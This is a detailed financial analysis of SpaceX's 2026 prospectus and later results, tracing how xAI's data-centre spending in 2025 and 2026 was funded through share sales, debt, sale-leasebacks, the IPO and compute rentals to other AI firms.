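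## May 2026: what the prospectus showed about who paid in 2025

The prospectus that SpaceX made public on 20 May 2026 showed that outside investors and lenders paid for most of the AI spending in 2025. It included a full cash flow statement and details of each company's loans and share sales. Starlink had about $3.0 billion left in 2025 after its own capital spending, but SpaceX's rocket business used slightly more than that. The only SpaceX money that can be traced to xAI is a $2 billion purchase of xAI's shares.

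Share sales were SpaceX's largest source of money in 2025, but a reader of the news coverage could easily have missed this. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026) gave the company's losses, capital spending, debt and cash, but left out the share sales. It also put Starlink's share of revenue "last year" at nearly 70%, but that was Connectivity's share in the first quarter of 2026, up from 61% in 2025.

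### Cash in and cash out

In 2025 operations brought in $6.8 billion and capital spending took $20.7 billion, counting xAI and X as part of SpaceX all year. Free cash flow was therefore minus $13,952 million, a shortfall larger than all the cash the three companies held when the year began. They nevertheless ended the year with more than twice as much cash as they started with. SpaceX's figures, with some of the smaller lines combined, are these:

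| 2025 | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Cash from operations | 6,785 |
| Capital spending | −20,737 |
| Securities sold or matured, minus purchases | 1,394 |
| Other investing items | −232 |
| New debt | 16,055 |
| Debt repaid | −6,858 |
| Shares sold to investors | 18,807 |
| Shares bought back | −1,125 |
| Other financing items | −529 |
| Exchange rates | 63 |
| Increase in cash | 13,623 |

SpaceX borrowed $9.2 billion more than it repaid, and share sales brought the total raised from outside to $28.0 billion. About half of that covered the shortfall between what the businesses earned and what they spent, and the other half was still in the bank on 31 December.

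The other investing items include $86 million that xAI paid for 49.9% of Stateline Power, a joint venture that will rent generating equipment to xAI for a data center campus. This was effectively AI spending, although it isn't counted as capital spending.

Some of the $6.8 billion from operations was money that the company had yet to earn or would soon have to pay out. Customers' advance payments for work not yet done rose by $1.9 billion, and SpaceX names its aviation customers as a reason. Unpaid bills and other liabilities rose by $1.8 billion. About $1.7 billion went into inventory, customers' unpaid invoices and similar items, which partly offset these increases.

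### Sixteen billion dollars of new debt

SpaceX attributes the entire $16,055 million of new borrowing to its AI segment. That is accurate, but the AI segment includes X, and X's new loan had nothing to do with data centers. The main items were these:

| Borrowing in 2025 | Month | $ million | Interest rate |
|---|---|---:|---|
| X term loan | February and April | 5,966 | 9.5% |
| xAI secured notes | June | 3,000 | 12.5% |
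| xAI fixed-rate loan | June | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| xAI floating-rate loan | June | 1,000 | benchmark + 7.25 points |
| xAI sale and leaseback | November | 4,507 (owed at year-end) | not stated |

In October 2022, the month Musk bought Twitter, the company took out two bridge loans of $3 billion each, which are short-term loans meant to be replaced with longer-term borrowing. In 2025, X used all of the $5,966 million term loan to pay off the bridge loans, so none of it went to servers. The new loan may have saved X up to about $105 million a year, because interest on half of the old debt could reach 13%.

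Refinancing debt from the Twitter purchase accounted for 37% of the new borrowing and 87% of the repayments. The remaining new debt, about $10.1 billion less about $0.9 billion of other repayments, could have paid for AI.

Some of that money may have gone to Twitter's lenders too. Another loan from the purchase, with $6.5 billion outstanding, stayed in place. At year-end rates, X's two loans cost about $1.4 billion a year in interest, roughly three quarters of the $1.8 billion of interest on all the company's debt in 2025. The AI segment had negative adjusted EBITDA, so it could not pay this interest out of earnings. After xAI bought X in March, the interest was most likely paid with money xAI had raised from investors and lenders.

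At the end of 2025, the combined company had $22.0 billion of debt, not counting leases. Of that, $12.5 billion still came from Twitter, and nearly all of the rest was xAI's.

xAI's $5 billion of borrowing in June is good evidence that lenders did not expect Starlink to stand behind it. The guarantors were xAI's own companies, including the ones that own and equip its data centers. SpaceX was not among them. The interest rates point the same way. The floating-rate loan cost 7.25 percentage points more than the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a standard benchmark for dollar loans. SpaceX had a $1.5 billion credit line of its own, on which it would have paid between 0.75 and 1.25 points above the same benchmark. It borrowed nothing on that line all year. If Starlink's profits had been available to repay xAI's debts, xAI should have been able to borrow far more cheaply, as it could once SpaceX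 owned it.

The credit line also limited how much debt SpaceX could carry. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, it took on so much debt from xAI and X that it went into technical default, meaning it had broken a condition of the agreement without missing a payment.

xAI paid no cash interest on the notes and the fixed-rate loan in 2025, because the first payments were due in January 2026. The year's operating cash flow was therefore somewhat higher than it would have been with a full year of payments.

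### Selling the servers and renting them back

The last large item of debt came from a sale and leaseback, in which a company sells equipment to an investor for cash and then rents it back. If the lease covers most of the equipment's useful life, the company has in effect kept the equipment, so accountants treat the deal as a loan secured on it. The equipment stays on the company's balance sheet, and the cash counts as debt.

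CTC, an xAI subsidiary with a data center campus, made a deal of this kind with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, in November 2025. SpaceX reports that xAI still owed $4.507 billion on the deal at the end of the year.

xAI probably received more than that at the start. The year's other large loans add up to $10,966 million, which leaves about $5.1 billion of the $16,055 million for the Valor deal. xAI also paid Valor $885 million before the end of the year, and SpaceX counted only $66 million of related interest as an expense, so most of the payment must have reduced the debt. If $5.1 billion is right, the deal raised the equivalent of two fifths of AI's capital spending for 2025. In return, xAI agreed to pay $6,986 million over the life of the lease, or about $1.9 billion more than it seems to have received.

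Antonio Gracias, the founder and chief executive of Valor, has sat on SpaceX's board since 2010. SpaceX did not yet own xAI when the deal closed, but after the merger three months later, his firm was collecting rent from a SpaceX subsidiary. SpaceX says that its own commercial agreements with Tesla are on terms at least as good as it would generally offer unrelated companies. It gives no such assurance in describing the Valor leases, and its board does not list Gracias among the directors it considers independent.

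None of this changes who supplied the money. Valor and whoever financed it put up the cash, and xAI has to pay it back.

### xAI sold nearly all the shares

The share sales were larger than the borrowing, and xAI accounted for at least 95% of them. It sold preferred stock, whose owners get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. In 2025, its Series D round raised $4.4 billion from outside investors at $36.56 a share, and its Series E round raised $13.5 billion at $75.46 a share. Together they raised $17.898 billion, the full amount SpaceX reports from preferred stock for the three companies that year.

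The other $909 million came almost entirely from common stock sold in the first quarter. SpaceX does not say which of the three companies sold it. Even if SpaceX sold all of it, the company raised only 5% of the total.

SpaceX issued no preferred stock of its own in 2025 and spent $522 million buying back common stock from current and former employees. Its outstanding preferred stock, from every round since the company's early years, had raised $6.5 billion at its original prices, and xAI raised nearly three times that amount in nine months.

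xAI also had money left over from earlier rounds. It had sold $13.0 billion of preferred stock in 2024, and the AI segment's capital spending that year was $5.6 billion. xAI was therefore probably still holding several billion dollars from investors when 2025 began, which would explain how it kept building in the first quarter, when it sold no preferred stock and had not yet borrowed the $5 billion.

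The timing of xAI's fundraising may also help explain the uneven spending during the year. The combined companies' cash fell by $3.0 billion in the first quarter, to $8.5 billion, just before AI capital spending dropped in the spring. xAI borrowed its $5 billion in June, just before the spending surged. The evidence is circumstantial, since xAI could have had other reasons for pausing. But this pattern would be expected of a company that had to raise money before spending it, not of one that could draw on Starlink's monthly subscriptions.

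### SpaceX's own money in xAI

Press reports said that SpaceX had invested $2 billion in xAI during 2025, and the share counts in the prospectus confirm the amount. xAI's Series D consisted of about 174.8 million shares. Outside investors held 120.1 million of them at the end of the year, and SpaceX says that it held the rest. SpaceX's 54.7 million shares, nearly a third of the round, cost $2.0 billion at $36.56 each.

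This purchase is missing from the cash flow statement because the recast accounts leave out transactions between SpaceX, xAI and X. The $18.8 billion from share sales therefore includes only money from outside investors, and xAI itself received closer to $19.9 billion from preferred stock.

SpaceX also spent $600 million on 11.8 million of xAI's common shares. It bought them from an existing shareholder, so none of the money went to xAI. The recast accounts show this purchase as a share buyback.

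The $2 billion supported xAI, but it was also an investment that gained value on paper. At the $75.46 a share that xAI charged in its next round, SpaceX's Series D shares were worth $4.1 billion. SpaceX never sold them, and they were canceled in the merger.

The AI businesses raised about $29.1 billion in 2025: $17.9 billion from outside buyers of xAI's preferred stock; $9.2 billion from borrowing, net of repayments; and $2.0 billion (7%) from SpaceX.

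### What each segment had left after capital spending

The financing figures show where xAI's money came from, and the segment results can show whether Starlink had much cash to spare. Without operating cash flow for each segment, the closest substitute is adjusted EBITDA minus capital spending.

For Connectivity in 2025, that is 7,168 − 4,178, a surplus of $2,990 million. For Space it is 653 − 3,832, a deficit of $3,179 million. For AI it is −1,237 − 12,727, a deficit of $13,964 million. The same calculation for all three years gives the following, in millions of dollars:

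| Adjusted EBITDA minus capital spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Connectivity | −853 | 351 | 2,990 |
| Space | −500 | −878 | −3,179 |
| Connectivity and Space together | −1,353 | −527 | −189 |
| AI | 759 | −5,286 | −13,964 |
| Whole company | −594 | −5,813 | −14,153 |

Starlink's surplus in 2025 roughly matched the rocket business's deficit, leaving a combined shortfall of $189 million. These two segments made up SpaceX at the time, so by this measure they had no surplus to put toward AI.

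The surplus was also new. Connectivity spent more than it earned in 2023 and had a surplus of only $351 million in 2024, when AI already spent $5.3 billion more than it earned. Connectivity's finances improved as Starlink's subscribers doubled during 2025 to 8.9 million, although average revenue per subscriber fell from $91 a month to $81. Starlink may have helped pay for AI in 2025, but it cannot have paid for much of the first Colossus cluster, which xAI built in 2024.

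Launching Starlink's satellites at cost flatters Connectivity at Space's expense, but it does not affect their combined total of minus $189 million.

### What the calculation leaves out

Adjusted EBITDA leaves out customers' advance payments, interest, tax and changes in inventory and unpaid bills. For the company as a whole, these items happened to nearly cancel out, with adjusted EBITDA of $6,584 million and operating cash flow of $6,785 million. They matter more for individual segments, because one side of the business received most of the advance payments and the other paid most of the interest.

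SpaceX says that its advance payments come mainly from Space contracts and from Connectivity's business and government customers. Crediting the full $1.9 billion increase to those two segments turns their combined deficit of $189 million into a surplus of about $1.7 billion. Inventory, mostly rocket parts and Starlink dishes, used $0.4 billion of that. Customers' unpaid invoices and some tax would reduce the surplus further. The rocket and satellite businesses therefore probably had a surplus of between $0.5 billion and $1.7 billion.

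The three companies paid $1.5 billion of interest in cash, and nearly all the debt belonged to X and xAI. Including the interest raises AI's deficit from $14.0 billion to about $15.4 billion.

The change in cash offers a rough check on this account. If the AI businesses raised $29.1 billion and used up $15.4 billion, they should have had about $13.7 billion left, and the combined cash of all three companies rose by $13.6 billion. The calculation ignores lease repayments, settlements with former Twitter staff and several other items, so such a close match is partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that most of the cash added in 2025 was money that xAI had raised and not yet spent. If so, xAI did not depend on Starlink to cover its bills that year.

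There is also some doubt about whether the $2 billion came out of Starlink's 2025 earnings. SpaceX spent a total of $3.1 billion on xAI's preferred and common stock and on buying back its own shares. That is well above the surplus estimated here, so SpaceX probably paid for part of the total from savings.

A loan from SpaceX to xAI would be harder to detect than the share purchase, which can be traced only because SpaceX had to explain a gap in the share counts. A small loan is possible, but a very large one is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because SpaceX had little cash left over and xAI had more than it needed.

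### The case for Starlink

The Starlink claim is still worth taking seriously, because SpaceX says something close to it in the prospectus. In discussing its sources of cash, the company writes that cash from its "core operations" helps to fund Starship, new satellites and "the construction of future data centers". It also says that it can move spending between segments as its priorities change.

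Both statements describe the company in May 2026, after the merger, and the first refers to data centers that SpaceX had not yet built. They are good evidence that Starlink's cash was available for AI by then, but weak evidence about 2025, because SpaceX's managers had no authority over xAI's budget that year.

Another argument is that nobody can say which dollar bought which server, so it may be fairer to treat all the cash as one pool and assume that the same mix of sources paid for every kind of spending. In 2025, operations supplied $6.8 billion, borrowing after repayments $9.2 billion, and share sales $18.8 billion. Operations therefore provided about a fifth of the pool, and by this reasoning paid for about $2.5 billion of AI's $12.7 billion of capital spending. Most of that $2.5 billion would be credited to Starlink, since Connectivity's adjusted EBITDA was larger than the whole company's.

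SpaceX and xAI were separate companies with separate bank accounts in 2025, so a Starlink customer's payment could reach xAI only if SpaceX chose to invest it, lend it or buy something with it. Treating their money as a common pool would make sense if they had been a single company. Even if it were pooled, outside investors and lenders supplied about four fifths of the money.

A more generous calculation would count all of Starlink's $3.0 billion surplus toward AI and assume that other money paid for the rockets. There is some reason to do this, because SpaceX chose to develop Starship. Without the $3.0 billion of research spending on Starship, Space would have roughly broken even after capital spending, and Starlink's surplus would have been free for other uses. Adding the whole increase in customers' advance payments brings the amount to $4.9 billion, a little under a third of AI's deficit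 after interest.

But then the money for Starship must have come from somewhere else, and it is hard to say where. SpaceX issued no preferred stock, did not draw on its credit line, and could have raised at most $0.9 billion from other share sales. Apart from its savings, the obvious source was Starlink. Starlink also needs Starship, which SpaceX plans to use to launch its next generation of internet satellites, up to 60 at a time.

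The $2 billion share purchase is the best evidence for the Starlink claim, because the company that owned Starlink paid cash directly to xAI. The purchase may also have mattered more than its size suggests. SpaceX took almost a third of xAI's first round of the year, at less than half the price that investors later paid, and may have encouraged others to join. If xAI was short of money that spring, as the drop in its spending may indicate, the $2 billion would have been more useful then than after the $13.5 billion round that followed.

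SpaceX's $2 billion share purchase covered about an eighth of AI's deficit, which was about $15.4 billion after interest. Starlink helped to pay for AI in 2025 if SpaceX bought the shares with Starlink's earnings rather than savings. Reuters' stronger claim, that SpaceX was "bankrolling" the AI push, is wrong for 2025. The buyers of xAI's preferred stock supplied $17.9 billion, more than the whole deficit, and xAI's lenders and Valor supplied most of the rest of what xAI raised.

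## January to June 2026: the bridge loan and the share sale

After SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, it could spend Starlink's money on data centers, but Starlink had little to spare. AI's capital spending in the first quarter was about ten times what Starlink had left after its own capital spending, and new investors and lenders again covered most of the difference. Starlink helped AI more by making it cheaper to borrow, because lenders could now be repaid from Starlink's earnings. In June, SpaceX sold $86 billion of shares to the public, nearly seven times AI's capital spending in 2025.

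### The first quarter

SpaceX's capital spending from January to March was $10,107 million, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 3 June version of the prospectus. That was almost two and a half times the figure a year earlier. AI accounted for $7,723 million, or 76%, and the increase went mainly to data centers on the ground. Operations generated $1,047 million in cash, so free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, about two thirds of the shortfall for all of 2025.

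The $1,047 million of operating cash flow included advance payments from Space and Connectivity customers, which added $1,153 million more than in the same quarter of 2025. Without that increase, operating cash flow would have been slightly negative.

The company also received at least $1.2 billion in product rebates, which it lists separately from capital spending. If they were all for AI hardware, which seems likely given their size, AI's share after rebates was 73%.

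Here is what each segment had left by the measure used above for 2025, in millions of dollars:

| January to March 2026 | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending | Left over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Space | −351 | 1,052 | −1,403 |
| Connectivity | 2,087 | 1,332 | 755 |
| AI | −609 | 7,723 | −8,332 |
| Whole company | 1,127 | 10,107 | −8,980 |

Connectivity's surplus was slightly smaller than a year earlier, when it was $804 million. Starlink had twice as many subscribers, but each paid 23% less on average, and SpaceX spent 64% more on satellites and ground equipment. Space, the rocket business, had a deficit nearly twice as large as Connectivity's surplus, so there was nothing left over for AI. The whole surplus would have covered 9% of AI's deficit.

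SpaceX's established businesses had no cash left over in this quarter, although the company describes its business model as using their cash to build new businesses. That description may be fair for how Starlink began.

SpaceX's cash and marketable securities fell only slightly, from $24.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $23.7 billion at the end of March, because financing brought in $7.1 billion after debt repayments and share buybacks. Share sales raised $7.4 billion more than in the first quarter of 2025. xAI also completed a second sale and leaseback of its equipment in January, and the debt on the two deals doubled to $9.0 billion. At the end of March, SpaceX also owed suppliers $2.7 billion for infrastructure, under a heading that had been empty in December.

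### Replacing the old debt

On 2 March SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan from a group of lenders. It was due in September 2027, with an option to extend it to March 2028. SpaceX used the loan to pay off X's two remaining term loans and everything xAI had borrowed in June 2025 at rates of up to 12.5%. The new loan's effective interest rate at the end of March was 4.58%.

The old debts came to about $17.5 billion and, judging by their rates, cost nearly $2 billion a year in interest. The new loan was larger but cost about $0.9 billion a year. SpaceX had to pay $1,164 million in penalties for repaying the old debts early: $425 million on X's loans, $221 million on xAI's loans and $518 million on xAI's notes. The saving on interest would cover the penalties in a little over a year.

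SpaceX recorded a loss of $1,526 million on the refinancing, more than a third of its net loss for the quarter. The penalties made up most of the refinancing loss, and the remaining $362 million was almost certainly borrowing fees that X and xAI had paid earlier and were still spreading over the lives of the loans. SpaceX recorded the loss below operating income, so it does not appear in the AI segment's results.

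The bridge loan made past borrowing for AI cheaper but paid for very little new equipment. After the old debts and penalties were paid, at most $1.4 billion of the $20 billion was left, and some of that went to interest already due.

The merger put SpaceX in technical default on its older credit line for a month, until the banks waived the default on 2 March. At the same time, they changed the terms to allow the refinancing, which moved most of X's and xAI's debt to SpaceX. In May they raised the credit limit from $1.5 billion to $5 billion.

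### Borrowing against Starlink's earnings

Lenders charged SpaceX between 0.75 and 1.75 percentage points over the benchmark rate for the bridge loan. In June 2025, xAI had paid 7.25 points over it. The bridge loan was cheaper partly because it was short and SpaceX was about to sell shares. But the bridge lenders also had a claim on the company that owned Starlink, while xAI's earlier lenders could rely only on xAI.

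The terms show how much Starlink mattered. At the end of each quarter, SpaceX's net debt could be no more than 3.75 times its EBITDA, where net debt means borrowing minus 85% of unrestricted cash. (The limit rises to 4.25 times for a year after an acquisition of at least $1 billion.) Applied to the adjusted EBITDA of 2025, the 3.75 limit works out like this, in millions of dollars:

| Segments counted | Adjusted EBITDA, 2025 | Net debt allowed |
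|---|---:|---:|
| All three | 6,584 | 24,690 |
| Space and Connectivity | 7,821 | 29,329 |
| Space and AI | −584 | none |

The loan agreement has its own definition of EBITDA, which may differ from the one in SpaceX's results, so these limits are approximate. But the last row would probably hold under any reasonable definition. Without Starlink, the company had no earnings to borrow against, and AI's losses reduced the limit by $4.6 billion.

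Connectivity's adjusted EBITDA of $7.2 billion was enough by itself to allow $26.9 billion of net debt under the limit. That is nine times the $3.0 billion that Starlink had left in 2025 after its own capital spending, and far more debt than that spare cash would justify.

SpaceX also agreed not to dispose of Starlink's assets, or any other major business, outside the group. The clause names Starlink, perhaps because the lenders were counting on it for repayment.

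After the refinancing, Starlink's earnings backed part of the 2025 spending, through the loan that had replaced the $5 billion xAI borrowed in June 2025. Starlink was in fact supporting AI in this way by the time Reuters published its article seven weeks later. Most of the debt SpaceX refinanced, though, dated from Musk's purchase of Twitter.

Starlink could not have supported spending at the first quarter's pace for long, even through borrowing. At the end of March, SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt and $15.9 billion of cash, and its net debt under the loan's formula was about $15.7 billion. It could add $9.0 billion of net debt based on the 2025 figures, but only $6.8 billion based on the latest four quarters, when losses from AI were larger.

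Each dollar of cash that SpaceX spends raises net debt by 85 cents. Another quarter with free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion would therefore have added about $7.7 billion to net debt and used up most or all of the room. If the lenders counted SpaceX's $7.8 billion of marketable securities as cash, the company could have lasted a few months longer. Either way, it would soon have needed money from new shareholders to keep building at that speed.

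### The share sale

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June 2026. The company sold 638,888,888 shares at $135 each, for a total of $86.25 billion. These included 83,333,333 shares that the underwriters, the banks that handled the sale, bought under an option to take extra shares at the same price. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the "gross proceeds" as $85.7 billion, and Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) gives the same total, but according to the prospectus, $85.7 billion is the amount left after fees and expenses.

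The new shareholders received 4.9% of the company. Based on the prospectus's figures, they had put in slightly more money than all earlier shareholders combined. The proceeds would pay for 11 quarters of AI capital spending at the early 2026 rate. Starlink would need almost 29 years to produce the same amount if its annual surplus stayed at the 2025 level.

SpaceX said it would use the money to expand its AI computing infrastructure, improve its rockets and launch sites, and add satellites, with anything left over for general purposes. It listed AI first but did not say how much it would spend on each, and it kept "significant flexibility" to change these plans.

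The list did not include repaying the bridge loan, although SpaceX had agreed to put the proceeds of a share sale toward the loan within six months of receiving them. Repayment could have taken $20 billion, or nearly a quarter of the total. A table in the prospectus showing what the company's finances would look like after the sale still had the full $20 billion outstanding.

A week after the share sale closed, SpaceX announced that it would sell bonds and use the proceeds to repay the bridge loan in full (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance*, 2026). The next day it priced $25 billion of bonds, due between 2031 and 2056, at interest rates from 5.35% to 6.65% (SpaceX, 2026). The average rate is about 5.9%, so the interest comes to nearly $1.5 billion a year, or about half of Starlink's surplus in 2025. SpaceX accepted a higher rate than on the bridge loan,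 but it got much longer to repay and could keep the money from the share sale for its expansion.

Credit analysts saw Starlink as a strength and AI as the main risk. The rating agencies Fitch and Moody's cited Starlink's recurring revenue, SpaceX's lead in launches and its large cash reserves, according to Jain's *SPCX Launches Bond Offering To Repay Existing Loans* (2026). S&P Global Ratings said the AI building program was holding the company's rating back, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). In Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026), Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management thought SpaceX's credit depended largely on Starlink's growth and on whether AI could support itself before the money from shareholders ran out.

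Some bond investors were wary as well. Orders reached almost $90 billion but fell to $73 billion by the time SpaceX set the final price, according to Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 billion bond sale meets skepticism from debt investors* (2026). That was less than three times the $25 billion on sale, compared with an average of about four times for highly rated bonds that year. Demand was strongest for the bonds due soonest, which suggests investors trusted SpaceX's finances more over five years than over thirty.

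Repaying the bridge loan would not remove the limit on debt, because the older credit line has one too. But the share sale made the limit irrelevant for now. SpaceX had about $101 billion of cash on 19 June and $29 billion of long-term debt, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* (2026). It therefore had no net debt under the loan's formula.

### What else the money has to pay for

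Analysts expected SpaceX to spend its new cash quickly. Michael Leshock of KeyBanc Capital Markets estimated that free cash flow could be minus $28 billion in 2026, Axios reported, and at that rate the proceeds of the share sale would last about three years. He may have underestimated the outflow, since four quarters like the first would total minus $36 billion. S&P expected deficits of billions of dollars "for the next few years", mainly because of AI. SpaceX expected to invest for several years before the AI segment had consistently positive adjusted EBITDA.

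Besides its data centers in Memphis, the company had expensive plans to buy Cursor and radio spectrum, build a chip plant, and put data centers in orbit.

In April 2026, SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor and agreed to supply it with computing capacity. SpaceX could buy the company for $60 billion, entirely in shares, or decline and owe it $10 billion: a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. After the share sale, SpaceX would have had to pay the $10 billion in cash, an amount equal to about four fifths of its capital spending on AI in 2025.

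SpaceX announced the all-share purchase of Cursor within days of its stock market debut. It mainly wanted Cursor's records of what programmers asked for, what the model wrote and what they changed, which it expects will improve Grok. It also wants Cursor's customers to use its models. At $135 a share, the price is about 444 million shares, or roughly 3% of SpaceX. The purchase doesn't use the money from the share sale, but SpaceX could have sold the same shares to investors for cash. It also won't count as capital spending, though its price is almost five times SpaceX's AI capital spending in 2025.

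In 2025 SpaceX agreed to buy radio spectrum licenses from EchoStar, an American satellite and wireless company, for about $19.6 billion. SpaceX wants them so that Starlink's satellites can provide faster service directly to mobile phones. It will pay up to $8.5 billion in cash, mostly by settling EchoStar's debts, and the rest in shares when the deal closes, which it expects in November 2027. Until then, it is also covering interest on EchoStar's debt, which will cost it $1.2 billion in 2026 and $0.8 billion in 2027.

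The cash portion, about $10.6 billion, is three and a half times Starlink's 2025 surplus, so Starlink has to cover a large bill before it can fund much of the AI spending. The contract also includes about 262 million shares, which it values at $42.40 each, or $11.1 billion. At the June offer price, they were worth $35 billion. Because licenses are not equipment, the purchase probably won't appear in the capital spending figures either, which would make Connectivity's share of investment look smaller than it is.

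SpaceX and Tesla plan to build Terafab, a plant that can produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. The chipmaker Intel joined them in April. SpaceX spends most of its AI budget on other companies' processors, and it says that making its own chips would protect it from shortages, improve performance and perhaps lower its costs.

The plant's size is much harder to take seriously as a near-term plan. A terawatt is a thousand times the combined capacity of Colossus and Colossus II, and would cost $25 trillion at the 2025 rate of about $25 million per megawatt. Making chips in-house should be far cheaper than buying them from Nvidia, but even at a tenth of that price, one year's output would cost 29 times what SpaceX raised in June. The share sale might pay for a first factory, but not for filling data centers with all the chips a plant of that size could make.

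The prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for launching AI computing satellites. By August, SpaceX planned to launch orbital data centers in 2027, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

SpaceX's main argument for putting data centers in orbit is that those on Earth are running short of electricity, while a satellite can draw on constant sunlight. It also expects advantages in cooling, and believes it is the only company with a commercially viable way to do this at scale. The plan depends on Starship. SpaceX wants to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. The first Falcon Heavy, the cheapest SpaceX rocket in the prospectus's comparison, cost about $1,400 per kilogram in 2018.

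Cheap launches would do little to reduce the largest expense, the computers, which SpaceX would have to buy or make whether they were in orbit or on the ground. Orbital data centers could save on buildings, land and electricity, but the satellites and launches would add costs. The case for them is therefore stronger if power shortages stop the company from building on the ground than if the aim is to spend less. They would also compete with Starlink's next satellites for room on Starship.

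SpaceX had not contractually committed to most of its AI plans. It had $25.5 billion of binding purchase commitments at the end of 2025, but the EchoStar deal accounted for about $19.6 billion of that, leaving at most $5.9 billion for AI equipment, rented computing and everything else. SpaceX says it may cut its AI spending if it needs fewer data centers than expected, or needs them later.

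## June to December 2026: spending, rented computing capacity and the first public results

SpaceX kept up its AI spending after the share sale. It spent $15.8 billion on AI in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.4 billion in the third, each more than xAI had spent in all of 2025. Investors still supplied most of the money, but other AI companies had begun paying to use SpaceX's computers. By the third quarter, the AI segment had higher adjusted EBITDA than Starlink and the rocket business combined.

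### April to June

SpaceX's capital spending in the second quarter was $18,369 million, and 86% of it went to AI. That AI spending was more than four times what the Space segment had spent in the whole of 2025, as Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) pointed out. The results release from SpaceX gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

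| April to June 2026 | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending | Left over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Space | −205 | 1,174 | −1,379 |
| Connectivity | 2,597 | 1,367 | 1,230 |
| AI | 1,146 | 15,828 | −14,682 |
| Whole company | 3,538 | 18,369 | −14,831 |

Connectivity was the only segment with an operating profit, but the Space segment used up all of Connectivity's $1.2 billion surplus and slightly more, so the two together again had nothing left for AI. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) nevertheless called Starlink the cash machine that funded everything else.

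Operations brought in $3,466 million in the first half of the year. Subtracting the first quarter's $1,047 million leaves $2,419 million for the second, so free cash flow was about minus $16 billion. This matches the cash burn Peers reported in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*. Much of the first-half operating cash came from customers paying early, as advance payments rose by $2.2 billion.

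The money raised in June easily covered the shortfall, and SpaceX ended the quarter with $100 billion of cash and marketable securities. It also kept borrowing against its servers. Its debt to related parties, which in December was all from the Valor leaseback, rose from $9.0 billion in March to $13.3 billion in June. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) notes that SpaceX's capital spending for the half-year excludes $3.9 billion of equipment it acquired through other financing, so AI's share of everything the company acquired was probably a little higher than its share of reported capital spending.

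The AI segment's revenue rose by $1,743 million from the first quarter to the second, and its adjusted EBITDA rose by $1,755 million. Almost all of the extra revenue turned into earnings, probably because SpaceX was renting out computers it already owned and was already running for its own research. The segment's research expense fell by $201 million over the same period.

### Renting Colossus to a competitor

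In May 2026 Anthropic, the American developer whose Claude models compete with Grok, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus and Colossus II. The agreement set a lower fee for the first two months. At the full rate, the payments would total roughly $45 billion. After the first three months, either company could end the contract on 90 days' notice.

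SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from unused computing capacity, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* (2026). It also warned that SpaceX would have to balance the customer's needs against its own, such as training the next version of Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a less flattering explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the first Colossus to its other data centers. If that is right, some of the hardware xAI bought in 2024 and 2025 was worth more rented to a competitor than used for Grok. The connection problems would also be another reason to doubt that the whole gigawatt in the prospectus worked as one machine.

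On 29 May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it should have filed copies of its Anthropic contracts, which a company must do if its business substantially depends on them. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's lawyers replied that the company did not depend on these contracts, because the exit clause let either side leave at short notice and other customers would readily take the capacity. Musk had written on X on 28 May that the short term was SpaceX's idea.

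A short contract helps the owner of the computers while rents are rising, because the owner can raise the price or take the machines back, but hurts it when rents fall. SpaceX has argued that it could do without Anthropic at 90 days' notice, but its computers would pay for themselves as quickly as it claims only if Anthropic, or another customer paying as much, stayed longer than that.

### The contracts that followed

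SpaceX signed two more large contracts in June. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia processors from October 2026 to June 2029, according to GKToday's *SpaceX Signs Computing-Power Agreement With Google* (2026). Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026) reports a smaller contract with Reflection AI, another AI developer. Anthropic also kept adding capacity. The maximum value of its contracts with SpaceX had reached $84.5 billion by late September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). A month later, Anthropic put the figure at $120.5 billion in the registration statement for its own share sale.

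| Customer | Monthly fee at full capacity | Runs until | Maximum total |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Anthropic, original terms | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | about $45 billion |
| Anthropic, as amended by October | about $3.1 billion | 2029 | $120.5 billion |
| Google | $0.92 billion | June 2029 | about $30 billion |
| Reflection AI | $0.15 billion | 2029 | $6.3 billion |

The totals in the last column are maximums, because the contracts can end early. Google and SpaceX can each end their contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) explains that Anthropic's two amended contracts have initial periods ending in January and March 2027, after which the same 90 days' notice applies. Anthropic could therefore be out of both contracts by the end of May 2027.

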